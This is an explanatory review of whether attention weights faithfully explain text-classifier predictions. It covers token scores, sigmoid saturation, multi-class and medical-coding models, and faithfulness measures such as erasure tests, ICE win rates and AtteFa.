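The token scores determine how different the alternatives can be. Any two tokens can reproduce the output alone if one scores below L and the other above it. If token i has the lower score, it needs a weight of (sⱼ − L)/(sⱼ − sᵢ), and token j gets the rest. When both tokens originally had almost no attention, the JSD between the new heatmap and the original is close to its maximum of 0.69. In the three-word review, any such pair must include "slow", the only word that scores below −0.7. A long review usually has many such pairs, unless its logit is near one end of the range of scores.

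This could explain why Jain and Wallace's search failed on patients whom the model predicted to have diabetes. If a few near-certain signs of the disease have the highest scores and most of the attention, no word with little attention scores above the logit, so moving the attention to those words cannot reproduce it.

Token scores also help to interpret the IMDB example in which the search put all the attention on one arbitrary word and the probability stayed above 0.998. The logit in that case equals the word's token score, which must have been at least ln(0.998/0.002), or about 6.2. The hidden vector of an arbitrary word was enough for a nearly certain prediction, because the encoder had spread the positive signal so widely that the attention weights had little effect on the prediction.

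### What a shuffle measures

Jain and Wallace's shuffling test gives one number per text, a median total variation distance (TVD). With a linear output layer, it is possible to work out what goes into that number. Exchanging the weights of tokens i and j changes the logit by (αᵢ − αⱼ)(sⱼ − sᵢ), so an exchange has no effect if the two tokens have equal weights or equal scores. Over all possible shuffles of a text,

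mean change in logit = −T · cov(α, s)

variance of the change = [T/(T − 1)] · (Σₜ αₜ² − 1/T) · var(s)

cov(α, s) is the covariance between the attention weights and the token scores, and var(s) is the variance of the scores, both computed over the text's tokens with T as the divisor. The formula for the mean holds because shuffling gives every token an average weight of 1/T, so the average logit after shuffling is the unweighted mean of the token scores. The variance formula is the standard result for randomly pairing two lists of numbers.

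The test's result therefore depends on three things. The covariance measures whether attention favours tokens that push the logit in a particular direction, which is closest to what a reader wants to learn from a heatmap. The variance depends on how concentrated the attention is and how much the token scores differ. The sigmoid then compresses the resulting change in the logit.

For "slow lovely film", the weight of 0.8 is equally likely to be assigned to each word, so the logit is −0.7, 0.7 or 0, with a mean of 0. The mean change is 0.7 and the variance is 0.33.

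Jain and Wallace partly separated these influences by plotting the median change in output against the largest attention weight in each text. When one word has a very large weight, evenly spread attention cannot explain why shuffling the weights barely changes the output. The remaining possible explanations are similar token scores and saturation. Tutek and Šnajder's single-vector probabilities show that similar scores are common in short texts, but changes in probability alone don't show how much saturation adds.

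### Saturation

If every token score in the example falls by 5, to −6, −4 and −5, the differences between the scores stay the same, and any change in the weights has the same effect on the logit as before. The table shows what happens when attention moves from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

| Token scores | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability |
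|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.168 |
| −6, −4, −5 | −5.7 | −5.0 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

In both cases the logit rises by 0.7, which doubles the odds of a positive label. The probability changes only one-fiftieth as much in the second case. This is because the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and approaches zero near 0 and 1. A researcher who looked only at the probabilities would conclude that attention matters in the first review but hardly at all in the second.

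Saturation also lets the adversarial search change the logit more when the prediction is confident. In text classification, Jain and Wallace accepted alternative weights if the predicted probability stayed within 0.01 of the original. The table converts this tolerance into logits.

| Original probability | Accepted range | Largest fall in logit | Largest rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
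| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | no limit | 0.70 |
| 0.002 | 0 to 0.012 | no limit | 1.80 |

At a probability of 0.01, the logit can rise 17 times as far as it can at 0.5. It can also fall without limit, so weights that make the review look even more negative always pass.

The model gave the negative review whose heatmap highlighted "waste" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. If a typical shuffle raised it from 0.010 to 0.016, the logit rose by about 0.48 and the odds of a positive label by about 60%. The same rise in the logit would have changed a probability of 0.5 by 0.12. These figures are approximate because the published probability is rounded, but they show that the shuffle's effect on the logit was not negligible. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results for trained adversaries have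 the same limitation, since they also use TVD between probabilities.

Probability is still the right measure for some purposes. If a hospital flags every patient above a fixed risk, it needs to know whether different attention would change the flag, and a doubling of very small odds may not matter. Logits also have no natural scale. One model can have larger logits than another because it is more confident, so a change of 0.7 can be large in one model and small in another. In the example, a change of 0.7 covers the whole distance to the decision boundary when the logit starts at −0.7, but only 12% of it when the logit starts at −5.7. A two-class experiment should therefore report the original logit, the change in it, and the change in probability.

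### How training sets token scores and attention

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, study how training shapes the two parts of this weighted average. They call the token score a polarity score and compare it with the attention score. In their main model, each hidden vector is the word's embedding, so a word has the same two scores in every text, though its attention weight still depends on the other words. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" received the largest weight because its attention score was the highest.

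Sun and Lu's analysis assumes balanced data in which every word is clearly positive, clearly negative or neutral. Under those assumptions, training tends to raise the polarity scores of positive words and lower those of negative words. It also tends to give both groups higher attention scores than neutral words, but this depends on the scaling factor λ, which divides the attention scores. A very large λ makes all the weights nearly equal. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for dot-product attention.

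| λ | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Baseball or hockey | Three newsgroup topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.5 |

On SST with λ = 10, the attention scores ranged from about −1.5 to 2, enough for one word to receive some 30 times the weight of another. With λ = 100, they ranged from about −0.05 to 0.1, so the heaviest word received about 16% more weight than the lightest, and positive words scored lower than neutral ones. Accuracy fell by one point. The polarity scores grew from about ±10 to about ±20 and determined the model's decisions. A heatmap of that model's attention would be almost uniform, but its polarity scores would still show which words made a review positive or negative.

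A classifier with scores of this size also saturates easily. If a word with a score of 10 receives half the attention and the other words are neutral, the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993.

Sun and Lu's equations contain a further consequence for the debate. Let the true label y be +1 or −1, and let β be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. On a single text, gradient descent pushes token t's attention score in proportion to

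y · β · αₜ · (sₜ − L)

If the model is correct and confident, β is close to zero. If the encoder has given all the tokens similar scores, sₜ − L is close to zero. In both cases, changing the weights has little effect on the output, and training on that text does little to adjust them. Saturation therefore complicates measurement and can also leave the attention on a confidently classified text poorly determined. The text's weights need not be arbitrary, though, because harder texts still shape the scoring function, whose parameters are the same for every text, and because β was larger earlier in training.

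### What the output layer adds to a heatmap

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with other explanations mathematically. The classifier it studies has a single multi-head attention layer followed by a linear output layer. In each head, a token's value vector multiplied by the output weights serves as the token score.

They derive an exact formula for the gradient and an approximate one for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words from a text, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a model with one head and a word that occurs once, LIME's score for the word is approximately

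(3/2) · (αₜsₜ − α′ₜs′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and s′ₜ are the attention weight and score of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If sₜ is zero, the word's attention weight has no influence on this explanation, however large it is. The gradient shares the leading term, the product of attention and token score. It also has a term proportional to αₜ(sₜ − L), which reflects how changing a word changes the attention it receives. Jain and Wallace excluded that term by holding the attention fixed.

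Attention weights also lack a sign. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, all the methods mark "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input show that it counted against a positive label. Attention ranks "popular" highest, and no other method does.

When a model has several attention heads, a heatmap usually shows the average or maximum of their weights. Suppose a word receives a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads, with a score of 2 in one and −2 in the other. The averaged heatmap shows 0.5 for that word, even though its two contributions cancel.

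Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods capture more useful information than attention weights alone. Their conclusion is convincing for this model, but much of the advantage comes from including the output layer, and a developer can also include it by displaying αₜsₜ. The formulas describe the score before any sigmoid is applied, so saturation does not affect them. The sign of this score determines the label. The formulas apply to a single layer without additional non-linearities. The LIME approximation also assumes a long text with no repeated words, though it worked in experiments on texts with repetitions.

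### Five or ten classes

When a text classifier has more than two classes, such as sport, health and politics, each token has a separate score for each class, but the model still has only one set of attention weights.

| Token | Weight | Sport score | Health score | Politics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| surgery | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| report | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logits are 3, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. Erasing "surgery" and rescaling the other weights changes the logits to 5, 0 and 0. Sport is still the top class, so an erasure test based on decision flips shows no effect. But the probability of health drops from 0.19 to 0.007, and "surgery" was the only reason it was as high as 0.19. The heatmap correctly marked the word as influential, but the word was not a reason for choosing sport.

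Whether a decision flips depends on the margin, the difference between the logits of the top class and its closest rival. Two erasures can change the logits equally, but only one may flip the decision because its text started with a smaller margin. No set of attention weights can flip the decision if every token, taken alone, favours the same class. In such cases, Serrano and Smith's multiple-erasure test can produce a flip only once every item is gone, when it replaces the pooled vector with zeros. They exclude texts whose predicted class doesn't change even then. Late flips can therefore come from texts where every token favours the same class.

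A flip rate is easier to interpret beside the rate for random erasures. The table gives both, as percentages of texts, for Serrano and Smith's sentence-level models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Classes | Flips, highest-weight sentence erased | Flips, random other sentence erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 10 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 10 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 5 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Yelp | 5 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

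The sentence with the most attention flips the decision about two to five times as often as a random one, so attention carries information about which sentences matter. The ratio is lowest for Amazon, perhaps because its reviews average only 4.3 sentences, so a random sentence is more likely to have a substantial weight.

In these models, the predicted class can stay the same even when the output changes, because the top class only has to stay ahead of the others. An identical output requires every difference between logits to stay the same. For an average Yahoo question, with six sentences and ten topics, the dimension count does not guarantee even one alternative set of weights with exactly the same output. Yet erasing the top sentence leaves the predicted topic unchanged in 91% of texts.

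In multi-class experiments, researchers should report changes in the margin and in the logit difference between specific classes. A raw logit is not informative by itself, because adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

### Questions with many possible answers

Jain and Wallace's looser tolerance of 0.05 for question answering allows many tiny changes. If 100 answers each change by 0.001, the TVD is 0.05. But the search can also concentrate the whole change on one answer. An answer's probability may then fall from 0.5 to 0.45, a logit change of 0.20, compared with 0.04 under the tighter tolerance for text classification. A fall from 0.97 to 0.92 is a logit change of about 1.03. The adversarial results for question answering and text classification are therefore not on the same scale.

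Shuffling is a more demanding test when there are more possible answers, because a random rearrangement has to preserve more differences between logits to leave the output unchanged. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's observation that shuffling rarely preserves predictions on the CNN questions. A deliberate search still has many alternative weights to choose from. A CNN article averages 761 tokens, and if the BiLSTM's hidden size of 128 applies to each direction, the pooled vector has 256 numbers. The weights can then vary in at least 761 − 1 − 256 = 504 dimensions without changing the output, however many answers there are.

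A looser tolerance is a poor way to handle a large number of possible answers. The logit difference between the chosen answer and the next most likely ones would show directly whether changing the weights made the model less certain of its answer.

### A separate heatmap for every label

Some tasks allow many labels to be correct at once. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They expected the evidence for each code to lie in a short passage that could be anywhere in the document, so their model, CAML, gives every code its own attention. For label ℓ it computes

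αₗ = softmax(Hᵀuₗ)

vₗ = Σₙ αₗ,ₙ hₙ

ŷₗ = σ(βₗ·vₗ + bₗ)

H contains the hidden vectors hₙ, each computed from a window of ten words. For each label ℓ, the vector uₗ determines where the attention goes, and βₗ determines how the pooled vector changes the label's logit.

A doctor can see a separate set of weights for each code, which solves one problem of multi-class heatmaps, but those weights are not unique. CAML has 8,922 labels, but each set of weights affects only one logit. For an average document of 1,485 tokens, at least 1,483 dimensions of alternative weights give that label exactly the same probability. If all the labels shared one set of weights, keeping every label's probability the same could impose up to 50 conditions, one for each number in CAML's pooled vector, and only 1,434 dimensions would be guaranteed.

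Saturation is an even greater concern. The average document has 15.9 correct codes, about 0.2% of the total, so an accurate model must give most codes a probability close to zero. If a code's probability is 0.002, its logit can rise by 1.80 or fall without limit while the probability stays within a tolerance of 0.01. An average over all codes would therefore make the predictions look insensitive to attention mainly because nearly all the codes are absent. It would be more informative to report changes in logits separately for predicted codes, codes near the decision threshold, and the rest.

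A heatmap of αₗ also omits βₗ. Mullenbach and colleagues built a second version, DR-CAML, whose training pulls βₗ towards a representation of the code's official description. This changes the effect of a passage on the prediction. According to *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), the attention indicates which regions of the text received more weight in the final classification. This is accurate but incomplete, because a region with a high weight and a token score of zero adds nothing to the logit.

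According to *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), label-specific attention is the most common approach in automated medical coding because it handles long documents efficiently. Researchers still extract explanations from the attention weights alone, and *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examines how faithful these explanations are for CAML and two later models. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) instead uses AttInGrad, which multiplies each attention weight by the size of the product of the gradient and the input. The gradient passes through the output layer, so this score includes information that a plain heatmap lacks. Because the score is never negative, it does not show whether a word counted for or against a code.

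### Non-linear layers and very large vocabularies

The formulas for token scores fail if a non-linear layer comes between the pooled vector and the logit. Suppose the hidden vectors of "not" and "bad" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output layer computes the logit as 4·min(z₁, z₂) − 1 from the pooled vector z. Either word alone gives a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. With equal attention weights on both words, the pooled vector is (0.5, 0.5), the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73.

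Moving all the attention to either word flips the decision, because the output layer responds to the combination of the two. Under the linear formulas, the change would be zero, because the two token scores are identical. For such models, researchers should rerun the output layer after erasing words separately and together, and report the actual change in the logit. In long texts, some alternative weights are still certain to leave the output unchanged, whatever layers follow, because they leave the pooled vector unchanged. These weights form a set of dimension at least T − 1 − m when that is positive.

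Translation systems and language models choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands. With so many classes, their number hardly limits the count, so exact alternatives are certain only when the text has more than m + 1 tokens. The same condition matters for the non-unique weights inside transformers. Decision flips are a poor measure here, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge. If "film" has a logit of 5.0 and "movie" has 4.9, a change of just over 0.1 in their difference can swap the words while barely altering the meaning. A much larger change of 5 leaves the output word the same if "the" leads the next-highest word by 7.

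Moradi and colleagues found that, in translation, function words survived changes in attention far more often than content words. Function words may depend less on attention, or the model may predict them by larger margins. Counting how often the output word changes cannot distinguish these explanations. Measuring the logit difference between the original word and a specified alternative, before and after the change in attention, would show how strongly attention affected each choice.

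### What it means when the output does not change

If a researcher moves most of the attention to different words and even the logit stays the same, then attending to those words instead would not have changed the model's output for this text. Jain and Wallace are right to object to a heatmap that implies it would have, and measuring logits instead of probabilities does not remove the objection.

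With a linear output layer, αₜsₜ is exactly what position t added to the logit under the weights the model used. The originally highlighted positions may therefore have contributed to the logit even if other weights produce the same total. For example, if a student scores 70 on every exam in a course, the final mark is 70 however the exams are weighted, but an exam that counts for 80% of the mark still contributes 56 of the 70 points.

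That exam explains how the mark was made up, but not what would have changed it. Much of Jain and Wallace's disagreement with Wiegreffe and Pinter is over this difference. Developers looking for the cause of an error usually need to know what would have changed the output, so for them an unchanged logit is strong evidence against relying on the heatmap.

An unchanged probability is much weaker evidence, because it has several possible causes. If the logit moved a lot, the sigmoid hid the effect. If the logit barely moved and the token scores are nearly equal, the encoder had already spread the answer across the text. If the scores differ widely but do not covary with the weights, the attention was not favouring the tokens that push the prediction in either direction. Only this last result is direct evidence against the attention mechanism's choice of tokens, and a published TVD cannot distinguish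 it from the other two.

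## Which measurements of faithfulness can be trusted

Because scores such as F1 cannot measure faithfulness, researchers have developed other measures, which mostly do not use the true labels. These measures differ in what the researcher does and what stays fixed.

| Measure | What the researcher does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Ranks the words with several explanation methods | Model and text |
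| Erasure | Removes the highlighted words, or all the others | Model |
| Erasure with retraining | Removes words from the whole data set and trains again | Architecture |
| AtteFa | Trains a second model to attend elsewhere | Architecture and data |
| Mutual information | Estimates how much each hidden vector reveals about the output | Model and texts |
| Planted cues | Adds words whose importance is known | Architecture |

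Erasure gives the best evidence for a model already in use, provided the researcher compares the effect of removing the highlighted words with that of removing random ones, and removes words in more than one way. Planted cues are the best check on the measures themselves, because they are the only case where the researcher knows the right answer.

### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace required faithful attention weights to correlate with other measures of importance. This makes the other measures a standard, so it matters whether they agree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five of them: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the model's activations on the real text with those on a neutral reference. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values using integrated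 gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively.

They used two sets of film reviews, two entailment tasks and a set of question pairs that may be duplicates. The models were a BiLSTM with additive attention and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer whose attention they combined across layers into one score per word. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant.

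| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The five other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the five other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, the other methods agree with one another even less than they agree with attention. If disagreement proved an explanation wrong, at most one method could be right. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge explanations. They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher.

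The BiLSTM results are less favourable to attention than this conclusion suggests. On IMDB reviews, LIME and integrated gradients agree with each other at τ = 0.65, but attention agrees with LIME at only 0.20 and with integrated gradients at only 0.22. LIME deletes words and integrated gradients use derivatives, so their agreement does not come from a shared formula. Attention is therefore the outlier on the kind of model and task that started the dispute. However, attention made little difference to these BiLSTMs' accuracy, which changed by less than one percentage point on every task when they were trained with equal weights. The encoder also mixes information between words, which could account for some of the disagreement.

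Rank correlation can also make similar heatmaps look unrelated. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film review in which nearly every method highlights "technically", yet the average τ between the methods is 0.01. Comparing only the top few words does not reliably solve the problem, because other studies cited in the paper found widespread disagreement there too. Neely and colleagues suggest checking whether explanations match human intuition for the use in question, but that would test plausibility and so cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

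Agreement varies by task as well. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studied models that summarise news articles and found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more closely than any other pair of methods, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.64. On DistilBERT, the τ between these two methods was never above 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.64 would not show that either method is faithful, because two methods can make the same mistake.

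### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Erasure tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour instead of with another explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define the two most common scores. Let r be the highlighted words, x \ r the text without them, and m the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

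sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. Lower sufficiency scores are better because they mean the highlighted words alone preserve the model's confidence.

In "slow lovely film", the model gives the negative class a probability of 0.67. If each hidden vector depends only on its own word, highlighting one word at a time gives these scores:

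| Highlighted word | Attention weight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| lovely | 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

"Slow" scores best on both measures. The scores also distinguish "lovely" from "film", which the heatmap does not.

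DeYoung and colleagues score a whole ranking of words by taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% in turn and averaging the results. The table gives their comprehensiveness scores for a model that passes BERT's output through a BiLSTM and additive attention.

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
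| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention is clearly better than a random order only on film reviews. On entailment, its sufficiency score is 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for a random order. LIME does best throughout, but the test is biased towards it because LIME also works by deleting words.

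The benchmark also includes human-marked evidence, and attention sometimes matches it well without affecting the output. In a task about clinical trial results, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with this evidence, against 0.014 for a random order, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002. The model predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues note that poor models tend to have poor rankings.

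Repetition in a text can keep comprehensiveness low even when the model used the highlighted words, as in Pawar and colleagues' court cases. Both scores also measure changes in probability, so saturation affects them.

### Text unlike the training data

Removing half the words of a review leaves a string that no reviewer would write. The model's confidence may drop because the string is strange, even if the missing words did not matter. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that a drop in performance could come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

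In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this objection is incomplete. They argue that within one trained model, the researcher clearly caused the drop by replacing some words. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs it partly reflects other things.

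They give the example of a developer who trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared on its own during this training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the starting parameters and the random seed. Every importance score still depends on that output.

Their remedy is to train the model on such inputs too. They pair each training text with a copy that has the same label but has had 50 to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed which explanations looked best. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points. The Anchors method searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves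 the prediction.

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training with missing words |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beat LIME by 8 points on the ordinary model but lost by 4 on the model that can handle missing words. A researcher who tested only ordinary models would have recommended the wrong method for the second model. But the remedy produces a different model, so it cannot be used to score the heatmaps of a classifier that a hospital already uses. Hase and colleagues add that the remedy may not completely remove the influence of the random seed.

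Hooker and colleagues proposed a different kind of retraining, called ROAR, which removes the supposedly important features from the whole data set and trains a new model on what remains. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* applies a repeated version of ROAR to a BiLSTM with attention and to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. The paper counts an importance measure as faithful if masking the words the measure selects lowers performance more than masking random words does.

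ROAR can reject a correct heatmap. Suppose that most negative reviews contain both "slow" and "dull", and that the original model used only "slow". After "slow" is masked, the retrained model learns to use "dull" and stays accurate. Repeating the procedure helps because the next round can mask "dull" too, but that round tests the explanations of a retrained model, not the original. ROAR also scores whole data sets, so it cannot check an individual heatmap, and its scores depend on the true labels.

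### Random baselines and two ways of removing words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, published in March 2026, leave the model unchanged. They compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size, so that any damage from strange text affects both. They first measure how much of the prediction the highlighted words preserve:

retention = [s(r) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

Here s(x) is the score of the original prediction, s(r) is the score when only the highlighted words remain intact, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text. The win rate is the share of 50 randomly drawn sets of words that the highlighted words beat, so an uninformative ranking should get about 50%.

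One removal method deletes the other words. The second replaces them with words sampled from other texts in the data set, excluding words that strongly indicate a label. In the paper's example, attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which preserves 79% of the prediction and beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. Replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39% of the prediction and has a win rate of 68%.

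The experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty average the attention over all layers and heads and keep the 20% of words with the highest average. The table gives attention's win rate as a percentage, first under deletion and then under replacement.

| Model | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Entailment (e-SNLI) | News topics |
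|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
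| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

On entailment, attention in Llama 3.2 has the highest deletion score of any model, 86.4%, but scores only 42.6% under replacement, worse than random words. A researcher who used only deletion would have called these heatmaps faithful. In the same model, words selected by gradients beat random words about 83% of the time under both methods, so replacement does not make every explanation of that model fail. There is much better evidence that Qwen's attention is faithful, since it scores about 77% under both methods.

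Gaps as large as Llama's are rare. The median difference between the two methods is about 3 points, and 24 of the 28 differences are below 10 points. In five cases, the two scores fall on opposite sides of the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. Which method gives the higher score also depends on the text. On long reviews, it is often replacement, probably because deleting four fifths of the review damages it badly.

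The random baseline is at least as valuable as the second way of removing words. Under deletion, attention does worse than random words in 4 of the 28 settings and gradients do worse in 14, which a raw sufficiency score would not have revealed. In a related test on the reasoning steps that language models write out, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with the win rate in 120 settings. The verdicts differed in 53, and in 49 of these the raw score was high although the selected steps did not clearly beat random ones.

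Their results also have weaknesses. "Gorgeous a seductive an" has more words than the deleted version but is hardly natural English, so both methods still give the model unfamiliar text. The wording of the prompt can matter more than the method of removal. With five different prompts, attention's win rate for GPT-2 on short reviews ranged from 43.4 to 72.7%. GPT-2 also classified only about a third of the entailment pairs correctly, which is chance level, so its heatmaps for that task explain predictions that are no more accurate than guessing. For GPT-2 on French reviews, the paper gives two win rates, 15.8% and 49.0%, for what appears to be the same setting.

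A further test on BERT shows that a random baseline can be too coarse. On 500 short reviews, attention never beat the random sets significantly. But with 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and after the study's correction for multiple testing, no review can count as significant unless at least 50 reach that minimum. Attention could therefore have beaten every random set in up to 49 reviews without any of them counting as significant.

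*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that faithfulness measures disagree substantially more about attention-based methods than about methods such as integrated gradients, so the choice of measure matters more when evaluating attention. It recommends preferring attention only when robustness is the most important requirement.

### A single score from a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary produces a curve that readers have interpreted in opposite ways. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, reduce it to one number, called AtteFa. They divide the total variation distance (TVD) between the predictions and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the attention weights by their largest possible values, so that both run from 0 to 1, and train an adversary to minimise

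loss = scaled TVD − scaled JSD

The score is then

AtteFa = min(scaled TVD / scaled JSD, 1)

A score near 0 means that the adversary moved its attention without changing the predictions. A score near 1 means that the predictions changed about as much as the attention did.

To check the score, Amini and Kosseim built artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words. Some words came from lists of positive or negative terms, and the rest were all "something". They expected attention to be easier to replace when more words reveal the label. The table compares a BiLSTM with a word-level network, which reads each word without its neighbours.

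| Sentiment words per text | AtteFa, word-level | AtteFa, BiLSTM | F1 of the word-level adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.030 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The scores broadly follow the expected pattern, but the last column shows a problem. With up to ten sentiment words, the word-level adversary no longer classifies the texts. If the base model is nearly certain of every label and the adversary outputs 0.5 for every text, the scaled TVD is 0.5. With the attention moved as far as possible, AtteFa is also 0.5 regardless of the number of sentiment words, which is why the score hardly changes between two words and ten.

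The loss function rewards this outcome. An adversary that copies the base model exactly has a loss of 0, whereas one that no longer predicts usefully and moves all its attention has a loss of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Giving both terms equal weight is still a choice of λ, although Amini and Kosseim present not having to set Wiegreffe and Pinter's λ as an advantage. The same collapse occurs on real data from IMDB, where the word-level adversary's F1 is 0.16, compared with 0.88 for its base model, and AtteFa is 0.38.

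The BiLSTM scores are low because the adversary's encoder can copy the signal to another position, even when only one word reveals the sentiment. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, a low score does not show that the original heatmap was wrong. The artificial reviews could be used to check directly whether the base model attends to the one sentiment word, but AtteFa does not include this check.

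### Mutual information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the hidden vectors with the most attention reveal the most about the output. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) ln[p(h, y) / (p(h)p(y))]

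Wen and colleagues collected the vector with the highest attention from every test text and estimated the mutual information between these vectors and the model's outputs, which is zero when the two are independent. They did the same for the vectors with the second-highest attention, the third-highest and so on, grouping similar vectors into 50 to 200 clusters to make the estimates possible. They then compared the ranking by attention with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks.

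The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. It was 0.92 for additive attention on a BiLSTM. When Wen and colleagues fixed that model's attention weights and retrained the rest, τ fell on every task, by 1.32 on the baseball-or-hockey posts but only 0.07 on SNLI. τ did not fall when they instead fixed the hidden vectors and retrained the attention. This is good evidence that additive attention learns to find informative vectors.

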